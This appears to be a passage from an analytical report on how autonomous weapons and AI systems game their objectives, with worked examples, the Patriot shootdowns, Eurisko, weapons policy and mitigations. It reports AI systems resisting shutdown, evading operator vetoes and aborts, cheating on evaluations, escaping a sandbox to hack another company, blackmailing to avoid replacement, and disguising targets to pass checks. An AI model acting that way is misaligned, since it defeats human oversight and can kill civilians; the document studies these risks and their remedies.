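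*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some language models interfered with shutdown in tests, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributes the behavior it studied to unclear instructions about whether the task or the shutdown took priority.

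### Lost links and late aborts

An enemy can also block a veto by breaking the link that carries it. A former Pentagon official writes in War on the Rocks that electronic warfare can break the links to remotely piloted systems, which is one reason militaries want weapons that can continue alone. According to Just Security, the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles while its operator looks for a target, could keep pursuing a target the operator had selected after losing its data link.

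Designers have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. A drone rewarded for completing its mission can earn more reward by cutting off vetoes, as in Hamilton's story, only if it is allowed to continue without contact. Requiring it to stop removes that incentive, but it also lets an enemy stop the drone by jamming the link.

Whether the commander is better off with a drone that stops when it loses its link or one that carries on depends on what the vetoes are for. In the original example, suppose each of the seven approved targets is worth 10 to the commander, and striking any of the three vetoed ones does harm *h*. If the enemy jams the link from the start, stopping is worth 0 and carrying on is worth 70 − 3*h*, so carrying on is better only if *h* is below about 23. That may be true if the vetoes mostly save ammunition, but not if they protect buses. The likelihood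 of jamming affects how often this choice matters, but not which rule is better. The drone's score counts every vetoed target as +10, so carrying on scores higher in either case.

An abort command tells a munition to break off an attack it has already begun, so the operator may have only seconds to send it. If the munition is rewarded for a hit, training it with simulated aborts can teach it to choose a dive that leaves the operator less time to send the command.

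| Dive | Chance of a hit if not aborted | Chance of an abort | Expected points without aborts | Expected points with aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 12 seconds | 90% | 20% | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| Fast, 3 seconds | 80% | 2% | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Training favors the slow, more accurate dive unless it includes aborts, in which case it favors the fast dive, which leaves operators less time to abort. Observers might see nothing wrong, because a fast dive also gives air defenses less time to shoot. Engineers could check by training a second copy without aborts and comparing how the two attack.

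### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on ending attacks, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2012 version limited only the time. The 2023 directive also requires that operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

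The directive does not require a veto over every attack. It defines a class of operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the Pentagon can also approve autonomous weapons outside this class. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that make the seeker likely to find only targets an operator selected. The definition does not require that anyone be able to recall the missile. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that the directive ensures that weapons "allow for termination", but the guarantee is weaker than that phrase might suggest.

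Under the rule on ending engagements, a weapon that loses its radio link may continue within its permitted area and time, unless its commander has made radio contact one of the operational constraints, which the wording allows. The time limit can also create a small incentive to fire at doubtful targets just before it expires. Unused munitions will add nothing to a drone's score after that, so a drone that loses no points for bad shots will fire its remaining munitions at such targets.

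Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behavior, which could include a drone avoiding its operator. The Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that a weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes its operating state. But the directive does not mention reward functions, and a tester who hadn't seen the drone's reward function might mistake flying behind a ridge to avoid the operator for good flying.

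In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement. Gallego worried that a hurried revision might cut back testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgment.

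The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill from June, is meant to let people supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force "when appropriate given system design". That qualifier might excuse a weapon built without a way to recall it. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee approved a defense bill the same month that emphasizes human judgment but urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

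### Weapons with nothing to gain from escaping a veto

Many real weapons have no incentive to resist recall or veto. A gun that defends a ship against missiles is rule-based and does not change its behavior to raise a score. A short-range missile may use learned software to steer during its last few seconds, but it has no model of its operator, and moving its fins will not disable a radio mast.

A weapon can

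 have the problem even without a model of its operator. The diving munition in the example had no such model, and training favored the fast dive because it scored more. The short-range missile is different because nothing it does can affect whether an abort reaches it in time. That would no longer be true if engineers let the same software choose when and how fast to attack.

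## Which weapons can game their objectives

Proxy gaming requires a process that searches for ways to raise a score, such as the training that favored the munition's fast dive. In some weapons this search happens during training, and in others it continues while the system is in use. Many fielded weapons have no such search once the engineers have finished their work.

### Where the optimization happens

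| Kind of system | Where the optimization happens | Can it game its specification? | Can it learn a wrong goal? | Can it misclassify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Engineers do it before the weapon is in use | No | No | Yes |
| Recognizer trained on labeled images | In training, against fixed labels | No, because its answers don't affect its next picture | It has no goal, but can learn a wrong cue | Yes |
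| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | In training, through its own actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose model that plans | In training, and again during each task | Yes, including in ways that never came up in training | Yes | Yes |

A rule-based weapon's rules may be badly wrong, but its errors don't move toward whatever earns the most points.

Training a recognizer does involve optimization, since the process adjusts the software's internal numbers until its labels match the ones people gave to the training pictures. The recognizer can learn the wrong cue, though it can't make its task easier by choosing what to look at. If every launcher in the training pictures stood in snow and every civilian truck on a dry road, the software might learn to recognize snow, which would work very well until the snow melted. This resembles the agent that ran right instead of fetching the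 coin, except that the recognizer doesn't pursue a goal. It gives a wrong answer, and the weapon acts on it. The distinction weakens if engineers retrain the software on strikes that it has itself recorded as successes, because its mistakes then become training labels.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning affects what happens to it next, so it can steer toward situations that score well. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, describes an agent that played a roadrunner in a computer game. It learned to kill itself to stay on the first level, where it knew how to earn more points than on the second. The air-combat agents learned in the same general way. If engineers stop training such an agent before they deploy it, it will not discover new loopholes in the field, but it will keep using any it found in the simulator.

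A general-purpose model, such as a large language model with access to software tools, also searches for ways to meet its objective while it works. It can find a gap in a new objective within hours, even though no training run rewarded it for using that gap.

Many weapons, like the small drone interceptor, combine several of these, so the classification applies to the parts of a weapon. The most important part to classify is usually the one that chooses the target or decides when to attack.

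Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead draw a single line between conventional autonomous weapons and those that need machine learning to function. That division suits a regulator worried about software failing in unfamiliar places, since recognizers and learned agents both do so, but it doesn't separate a weapon that makes mistakes from one that exploits its score. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) lists reward hacking and resistance to shutdown among the risks of autonomous weapons in general, and illustrates them with hypothetical scenarios. In one, a system has to reduce the enemy's presence by minimizing the sound of gunfire, and it attacks construction sites and fireworks. A learned agent that earned points for silence might well do that. A rule-based weapon that fired at loud noises would hit the same construction sites, but only because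 it had mistaken them for guns. Engineers could fix the rule-based weapon by giving it a better description of gunfire, but the learned agent would still earn points for silencing anything noisy, even if it could tell a rifle from a jackhammer.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Rule-based weapons such as the American Patriot missile system can kill the wrong people without gaming their objectives. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

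The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defense. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. IFF is a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado met the flight criteria as it began its descent, and it didn't reply to the IFF query.

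The criteria were very broad because their authors had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also listed a series of other failures:

- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display.
- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.
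- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.
- The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

American investigators focused more on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. A working IFF would have saved the Tornado, but tighter criteria might have saved it too. Of the two, only the criteria involved a choice about what should count as a missile.

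After that shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, recounts in *Patriot Wars* that electromagnetic interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor turned on its seeker, there was no ballistic missile to hit, and it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

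*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation traced the loss of the jet to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, because in both incidents the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His earlier study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), found that operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified aircraft. The developers never fully fixed the problem in later software, and the crews' training did not cover it.

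Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in that campaign, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriots therefore shot down only about one in every 20,500 flights, although many of those flights probably never came near a Patriot battery. As with the invented truck recognizer, a very low error rate was still too high because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

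The rule was a bad proxy because it treated anything that descended like a missile and didn't answer as an enemy missile. But the computer received no reward for firing and didn't search for ways to fire more often, and these investigations don't suggest that crews fired to raise a tally. Tighter criteria would have removed that error without changing the rest of the system's behavior, whereas an agent rewarded for launches would have searched for another way to meet the launch criteria.

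Patriot's designers reused a rule in conditions it did not suit, which looks a little like goal misgeneralization, although the software had not learned the rule. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works much lower, among airliners, fighters and returning bombers.

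Misidentification is still a danger. On March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The announcement did not name the weapon or the cause, so the incident can't be assigned to any of the four classes.

### Eurisko's fleets

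A search can exploit rules without using a neural network. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that modified, combined and tested written concepts and rules of thumb. Lenat (1983) lists the design of naval fleets among eight fields in which he tried it. The fleets were for a tournament based on Traveller, a science-fiction game in which each player designed a space fleet for no more than a trillion imaginary credits.

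*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how the program worked. Lenat gave it 146 concepts from the game, each with a numerical "worth". Eurisko designed fleets and adjusted both the designs and the numbers over some 10,000 simulated battles. It found, for example, that ships could easily carry enough armor to stop energy guns, and it lowered the worth of those guns from 500 to 100. Each morning Lenat read the results, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes.

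Most human players brought about 20 agile, lightly armored ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In the first battle it lost 50 ships and sank 19. At that rate, it would have lost about 53 ships in sinking all 20 of its opponent's, leaving it with more than 40. It also had a tiny unarmed vessel that was practically impossible to hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat had survived round after round. Eurisko won the 1981 tournament easily. The organizers changed the rules and published the final version only about a week before the 1982 tournament, but Eurisko won again. They then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

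Whether this was gaming depends on what the rules were for. Eurisko's objective was to win, and it won within the rules. But the organizers also wanted varied and interesting battles, and their rules were a poor proxy for that.

Human players had found loopholes too. Housman (1982) notes in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of proposed changes, that missiles weighed nothing, so a ship could fire them forever, and that some games had run past 400 turns without a result. Players bought single batteries of weapons they never meant to fight with, because a quirk in the damage rules made them useful for absorbing hits. Others used robots to get around the limit on pilots. Housman proposed a patch for each problem, but one commenter on the draft worried that a new rule about concentrated fire would let players hide huge warships between two fighters. Much like an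 engineer repairing a reward function, the organizers were closing loopholes, and dozens of people were searching for more.

Eurisko also gamed Lenat's own measure of worth. He noticed that the worth of one newly invented rule of thumb kept rising, although the rule did nothing useful. It looked for concepts that already had high worth and entered its own name as their creator. This was specification gaming, decades before modern language models, in a program whose every concept a person could open and read.

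Eurisko's search took place before the tournament, on a computer in Lenat's office. The ships in its fleet did not learn or plan, and a person could have built them from a list of parts. A missile with hand-written rules could likewise carry an exploit if engineers had used a search program to set its thresholds and scored each setting in a faulty simulator. The "no" in the first row of the table holds only if nothing like this happened during design. This lesson for weapons holds even though Lenat credited himself with 60 percent of the tournament victory and Eurisko with 40. It also holds if the win reveals more about Traveller than about the program, which it may, since a game decided mostly by fleet design suits anyone who can simulate thousands of battles.

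### Does the search have to be inside the weapon?

One view is that gaming is a problem only for a small class of systems, which excludes most fielded weapons. Mines, radar-seeking drones and missile-defense guns have no search process, and image recognizers have none once their training ends. When they hit the wrong thing, engineers can find and correct the faulty condition or the gap in the training images, and the system will not look for a way around the fix. On this view, warning that a mine might resist shutdown wastes attention that should go to error rates, maintenance and crew training. The Patriot case supports this view well, because the investigators' remedies of tighter criteria, better IFF and more thoughtful operators all address mistakes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a related position, common in defense policy, that existing rules on testing and training already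 cover weapons that use AI.

The opposing view is that a fixed proxy still gets exploited, because people search for its weaknesses. Enemies have the clearest motive. The North Vietnamese hung buckets of urine in trees after working out what the American sensors detected. Eckersley points out that trained recognizers are open to a more precise version of this trick. Researchers put markings on a model turtle that made image software classify it as a rifle. Attackers can find such markings fairly efficiently without seeing inside the software, as long as they can observe its outputs.

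If a weapon's targeting rule never changes, the enemy can keep trying new decoys against it. If each new design has a 5 percent chance of fooling the weapon, an enemy who tries 50 independent designs has a 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> = 92 percent chance of finding at least one that works. It can then use that design until someone updates the weapon. The enemy needs to know which decoys drew fire, but it can usually tell from the craters.

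Commanders and designers also search for options that score well. One Israeli officer said that the threshold for Lavender's list was lowered on days when there were too few targets. Designers can exploit a test without meaning to. Suppose a company builds 100 versions of a recognizer, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent, and tests each on 1,000 pictures. If their errors are independent, luck alone will give the best version a score of about 92.4 percent, and the company will probably choose that version and quote its score.

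Both sides could agree on every fact here and still differ over whether to examine the weapon or everyone who uses, builds or fights it. The first view is right about the machine and helps an engineer decide which failures to test for, but the second is a better guide to what will happen in a long war. However, people and learned agents aren't equally dangerous when they search for gaps in the objective. People search slowly, some of them have scruples, and they have their own purposes, such as an enemy who wants to waste the weapon's munitions or an officer who wants to fill a list. A learned agent may try millions of actions and exploit a gap that no person would have wanted to use, for example by flying behind a ridge to lose contact with its own operator.

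### Are the warnings premature?

On a third view, learned agents and planning models can game their objectives, but warnings about military AI overstate the near-term risk. The best evidence for this view is the performance of automated weapons already in use. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Anyone who wanted to withdraw Patriot because of two friendly-fire incidents would have to weigh them against what those nine missiles would have hit.

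People who hold this view can also point out that many of the alarming examples are hypothetical, like those of Colijn and Podar, or come from tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behavior. In one such test from June 2025, leading models regularly blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. CNAS concedes that critics reasonably called such scenarios unrealistic, and that by March 2026 misalignment had been worse in experiments than in real use. It adds that the main obstacle to using these systems in national security had so far been limited capability rather than misalignment.

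The paper replies that a failure in a contrived test is still a failure, and makes it harder for developers to vouch for the system in other settings. It also argues that misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than the intended objective, differs from ordinary unreliability. An unreliable system may correct its own errors, while a misaligned one may take a series of steps toward the wrong goal. A misaligned system can also produce worse results as it becomes more capable.

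A little arithmetic makes this last claim more precise. Let *c* be the chance that a weapon hits whatever it aims at, and *q* the share of cases in which the goal it has learned picks out a target its commander would want. Count a right hit as 1 and a wrong hit as −*k*. The average value of an attack is then

*V* = *c*[*q* − *k*(1 − *q*)].

Capability, in the sense of *c*, multiplies the expression in brackets. If *k* is 20, that expression is positive only when *q* is above about 95 percent. The figures below are invented.

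| Conditions | Learned goal matches the intended one | Value if it hits 50% of the time | Value if it hits 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 100% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Battlefield | 90% | −0.55 | −0.99 |

The improvement looks excellent on the test range but nearly doubles the harm in battle. As with the coin, testing on the range would not reveal the problem.

The argument overlooks that better training can raise *q* as well as *c*. CNAS partly acknowledges this by saying only that greater capability might worsen outcomes. It also reports that after OpenAI and Anthropic released some models with pronounced reward-hacking tendencies, both companies released more capable models that misbehaved less, so capability and misalignment don't have to rise together. But engineers can measure *c* directly by firing at targets, while they can measure *q* only in situations they have thought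 of.

Unlike a missile's steering software, a general-purpose model may detect that it is being tested. On some evaluations, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A test of such a model can therefore overstate *q* even in the conditions it covers. CNAS also suggests, more speculatively, that stories about military AI turning on its operators may influence models trained on them. Colonel Hamilton's story could have that effect only on a system trained on text.

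### Cheating by frontier models in 2026

Evidence that planning models game their objectives became much stronger in 2026. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (July 2026) reports three findings.

| Who tested the models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models | The hardest tasks in its collection | At least one in six successful completions involved cheating |
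| UK AI Security Institute | Its own evaluations, published in July | Every frontier model tested cheated or tried to |
| OpenAI | A cybersecurity test in a sealed environment | The models broke out and hacked another company to get the answers |

METR's figure is a share of successes, so it leaves out failed attempts to cheat. If models complete 60 hard tasks, at least 10 of those completions involve cheating, and an evaluator who counted all 60 as honest would overstate the honest successes by at least a fifth. The figure doesn't apply to easier tasks, where a model has less reason to look for a shortcut. The British result doesn't include a rate, and a model that tried to cheat only once would count.

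The OpenAI incident is only one case, but it is the most striking. The company was testing two models, one of them unreleased, without giving them internet access. The models found unknown software flaws, moved through OpenAI's internal network to a computer that was online, and inferred that the test answers were probably stored at Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and data. Without being told to, they broke into its systems using stolen passwords and further flaws. CNAS thinks OpenAI probably did not know what had happened until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack. The incident also weakens the argument that serious misbehavior occurs only in contrived scenarios, because the models hacked a real company during an artificial test.

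These findings don't show how often weapons game their objectives. A model that works on a computer can often reach the files that determine its score, and cheating may take a few lines of code. Neither a recognizer in a drone nor a missile that matches radar signals can reach such files. For a learned agent that flies an aircraft, the findings are at most indirect evidence. They confirm that training for high scores can produce systems that exploit the scoring, which engineers already knew from simulators.

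Concerns about proxy gaming apply much more directly to general-purpose models in command posts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, a language model intended for command, targeting and writing reports, among the military systems that companies had demonstrated by 2024. Such a model can affect whom a weapon hits without controlling the weapon. Suppose officers ask one to prepare strike plans and accept only those that pass an automated check for nearby civilians. The model could look harder for isolated targets, or it could pass the check by describing an occupied building as a warehouse. In the second case, the missile that carried out the plan might be a simple rule-based weapon working correctly, and testing it would not reveal the problem.

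## Ways to constrain a weapon's objective and where each fails

An engineer who wants a weapon to spare civilians can deduct points for each civilian it kills, or can set a limit on deaths and let training raise the score only within that limit. Let *R* be the points for destroying targets and *H* the number of civilians killed. With a penalty, training maximizes E[*R*] − *λ*E[*H*], where *λ* is the number of points that one death costs. With a limit of *d* deaths per mission, the objective becomes

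maximize E[*R*] subject to E[*H*] ≤ *d*.

In the invented example below, a launcher is worth 1 point and every figure is an average per mission.

| Policy | Launchers destroyed | Civilians killed | Score if *λ* = 1 | Score if *λ* = 2 | Score if *λ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Moderate | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 | −10 |

The weight sets how many deaths a launcher is worth, and each of these three weights favors a different policy. A weight of 2 and a limit of 0.5 deaths both favor the moderate policy. But suppose the enemy brings up twice as many launchers, so that each policy destroys twice as many without killing more civilians. With a weight of 2, the aggressive policy now scores 16 and the moderate one 15, so the penalty permits four times as many deaths as before. The limit still favors the moderate policy. A lawyer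 might prefer the penalty here, since proportionality also tolerates more harm when the military advantage is greater, but the law doesn't specify a value for *λ*.

Engineers often enforce a limit on harm by adjusting the penalty for it during training, raising the penalty when harm exceeds the limit and lowering it when harm falls below. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei tested this at OpenAI in 2019 on simulated robots that had to reach goals without running into hazards. Robots trained only for reward largely ignored the hazards. Robots trained with the adjustable penalty kept their average harm near the limit but earned much less reward.

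A limit on average harm still permits a rare disaster. A policy that kills nobody in 999 missions and 400 people in the thousandth averages 0.4 deaths per mission, so it meets a limit of 0.5. Legally, proportionality applies to each attack, so harmless missions do not offset a disproportionate one. Engineers can instead limit the average over the worst 1 percent of missions, which for this policy is 40 deaths. This limit is better but harder to check. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of a disaster is below one in 1,000 missions, engineers would need to simulate about 3,000 missions without one, and the simulator would have to include the conditions that would cause one.

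Recorded harm is also a proxy. If the simulator counts only people a camera can see, training under a limit on recorded harm will favor strikes on buildings, because the people inside aren't counted.

### Blocking forbidden shots

A block is software that sits between a learned agent and its weapons and stops certain shots, however many points they would earn. Places are the easiest to protect this way. The watchdog tested at Eglin kept a drone inside a boundary, and the X-62A's safety trips kept it above a minimum height. But a block on striking schools would not have saved the school in Minab if the block had relied on the same outdated database that planners used.

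Protecting a kind of object is harder, because the software has to recognize it. Software that recognizes 99 percent of buses would let through one in 100 shots at them if the agent fired at random. But if the agent earns points for hitting buses, training will lead it toward the ones the software misses, perhaps those seen from above at dusk, because only those shots score.

In a 2017 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, a person watched an agent learn Atari games for about four hours and blocked its disastrous moves. The researchers then trained software to block the same kinds of moves. In games where the disasters were simple, the software prevented all of them. In Road Runner, where the person was trying to stop the deliberate deaths that Eckersley describes, the software prevented most but not all of them, because the agent found situations in which it failed to recognize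 the danger.

A block is therefore safest as a backup for a reward that already gives the agent nothing for hitting buses. It also works only if the agent has a harmless alternative to the forbidden action. A circling drone can hold fire, but a munition in the last second of its dive may have no safe place to land.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who devised the off-switch game, proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a machine should use its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The machine considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely the designer would have been to write this rule under each. In symbols,

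P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the environments they had in mind. Suppose an engineer gives a drone 1 point for hitting anything shaped like a launcher and trains it in a simulator without buses. The true value of hitting a bus might be +1, 0 or −50. All three would have led to the same behavior in that simulator, so the written reward doesn't favor any of them. If the drone initially assigns them equal probability, the expected value of hitting a bus is (1 + 0 − 50)/3, or about −16, and it holds fire. A drone that maximized the written reward would fire at any bus that looked enough like a launcher.

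The researchers tested the idea on a simulated robot whose designer had not thought about lava. On maps with lava, a robot that followed the written reward drove through it. The new method, combined with cautious planning, helped robots avoid it.

The method can make things worse if the simulator did contain buses and the engineer forgot to penalize hitting them. The drone would treat the omission as evidence that buses don't matter, since a designer who cared about them would have noticed the drone hitting them in simulation. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. This assumption is doubtful for a weapon, because the engineer may write the reward years before a commander decides what a particular attack is for.

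An enemy can also exploit a weapon's caution about anything unfamiliar. If a drone holds fire whenever it encounters something that was not in its simulator, the enemy can protect a launcher by attaching an odd object to it.

### Stopping short of the highest score

Another approach is to assume the score is flawed and limit how strongly training optimizes for it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which considers the choices a trusted source, such as experienced crews, would make and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of them. If the trusted source causes an average harm of *c*, the quantilizer causes an average harm of at most *c*/*q*. Suppose crews would hit a bus in one of every 10,000 choices. A quantilizer that picks from the top-scoring tenth would hit a bus at most once in 1,000 choices, even if all the choices that hit a bus were in that tenth, whereas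 a system that always took the highest-scoring option might hit one every time.

This guarantee applies only to a single choice. A drone that quantilizes three decisions in a row with *q* = 0.1 could be up to 1,000 times as likely as the crews to carry out a bad sequence. It will also rarely find a tactic that the crews would not have found, although finding such tactics is much of the reason for using a learned agent.

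Laidlaw and colleagues, whose looser definition of reward hacking starts from a reference policy, have a related remedy. They let training raise the proxy but charge the new policy for departing from the reference. Let *G*<sub>proxy</sub> and *G*<sub>true</sub> be the gains over the reference policy, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference. Let *r* be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, and let *D* measure how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. Then, if *r* is positive,

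*G*<sub>true</sub> ≥ [*G*<sub>proxy</sub> − √((1 − *r*²)*D*)] / *r*.

With a correlation of 0.8, a policy that gains 0.4 on the proxy at a distance of 0.25 must gain at least 0.125 on the true reward. A policy that gains 0.5 at a distance of 1 scores higher on the proxy, but under the formula it could lose up to 0.125 on the true reward.

In simulations that included traffic control and insulin dosing, unrestricted training on a proxy produced policies with lower true reward than the reference policy. Penalizing policies for departing from the reference policy generally did much better. It worked best when the penalty took into account the situations a policy reached as well as the actions it took.

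In the launcher example, policy B hits buses and policy A never does, so *D* is infinite and any penalty on *D* rules B out. But the method needs a trusted policy worth staying close to. Recordings of Ukrainian drone crews, for example, would reflect their points list. An enemy who changes tactics can also put the weapon in situations where the trusted policy was never good.

### Checks by people

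Organizations can judge success by a measure that does not affect anyone's reward. Askonas thought body counts would have remained useful if headquarters had collected them in secret, and Leike and colleagues used hidden scores in much the same way. The measure loses some of its value once people use it to decide which system to field. If engineers train 50 agents and field the one with the best hidden score, that score becomes a target too, although choosing among 50 agents optimizes for it far less than millions of training steps would.

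Audits work against false claims if the penalty is large enough to make up for the claims that go unchecked. If a false claim earns 12 points and auditors check one claim in ten, nine unchecked false claims earn 108 points for every one caught, so the penalty for a detected claim must exceed 108 points. Such audits do not penalize a true claim for a strike that was not worth making.

Officials can also change the objective's weights, as Ukraine did after learning from soldiers' complaints that drone teams were ignoring approaching infantry. The people harmed by a learned agent may be unable to complain, and engineers would have to retrain and retest the agent after every change.

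The most familiar safeguard is human approval of each strike. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier human input cannot replace control while a weapon is in use, and that these weapons may need to operate at human speed. But a person adds little if he approves whatever the machine proposes. Linda Skitka and colleagues showed how easily this happens in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to point out an event, people using it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people without the aid. Both groups had working instruments that showed the event.

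The participants were students, not trained targeting officers, so the exact figures may not apply to officers. But wartime experience is consistent with the results. Patriot crews had learned to trust a system that misclassified aircraft, and Israeli officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each junior target.

The value of human approval depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If software proposes 1,000 strikes and 50 are wrong, a careful reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors lets 10 through, while a hurried one who catches 20 percent lets 40 through. The record shows human approval in both cases. Commanders can improve review by giving reviewers enough time and testing them with some proposals known to be wrong. They should not reward the software for approved strikes, because it could then learn to make bad proposals look good, like the robot hand that only seemed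 to hold its object.

### Limits on targets, time and place

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to restrict the conditions in which a weapon operates, whatever its objective. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't predict. It would limit the duration, area and scale of use for other autonomous weapons, allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and require that people can supervise them and switch them off. The ICRC thinks commanders can judge every possible strike in advance only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

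The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank is much less likely to change status while a drone is in the air.

The effects of limiting area and time also multiply. Suppose two civilian trucks enter each square kilometer every hour, and a drone's software mistakes 1 percent of them for military ones.

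| Permitted operation | Civilian trucks seen | Trucks mistaken for targets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 square kilometers for six hours | 1,200 | 12 |
| 4 square kilometers for 20 minutes | 2.7 | 0.027, or one in every 37 missions |

Narrowing a weapon's scope, such as its operating area or number of munitions, leaves fewer perverse ways to satisfy its objective. A drone that cannot leave its assigned area cannot attack a radio mast outside it, and one that carries two munitions cannot hit 20 decoys. These limits reduce the maximum harm but don't correct the objective. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, a proxy can remain hackable even among the few policies the limits allow. The limits also cover weapons that can't game an objective, so a regulator can apply them without inspecting a reward function.

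Geographic limits depend on the weapon knowing where it is, so an enemy who feeds it false satellite signals can shift the area in which it attacks. Someone also judges before launch that no civilians are present, and that judgment may be out of date by the time the weapon arrives.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed such limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties decide by consensus. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, called for limits on the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements. It also said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, including through machine learning during use. That would stop a weapon from learning new exploits in the field, but it would not remove any it had learned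 in a simulator.

By August 2026 the draft no longer restricted these weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wanted that restriction back, but still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that in the last hours before the group adopted the text, American and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" and a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

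The group adopted its report on September 4. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), its definition covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. In that piece, the legal scholar Aurel Sari warns that sensors and analytical software might count as parts of such a weapon merely because they can feed into it. This breadth could be useful because an exploit may enter through the targeting software.

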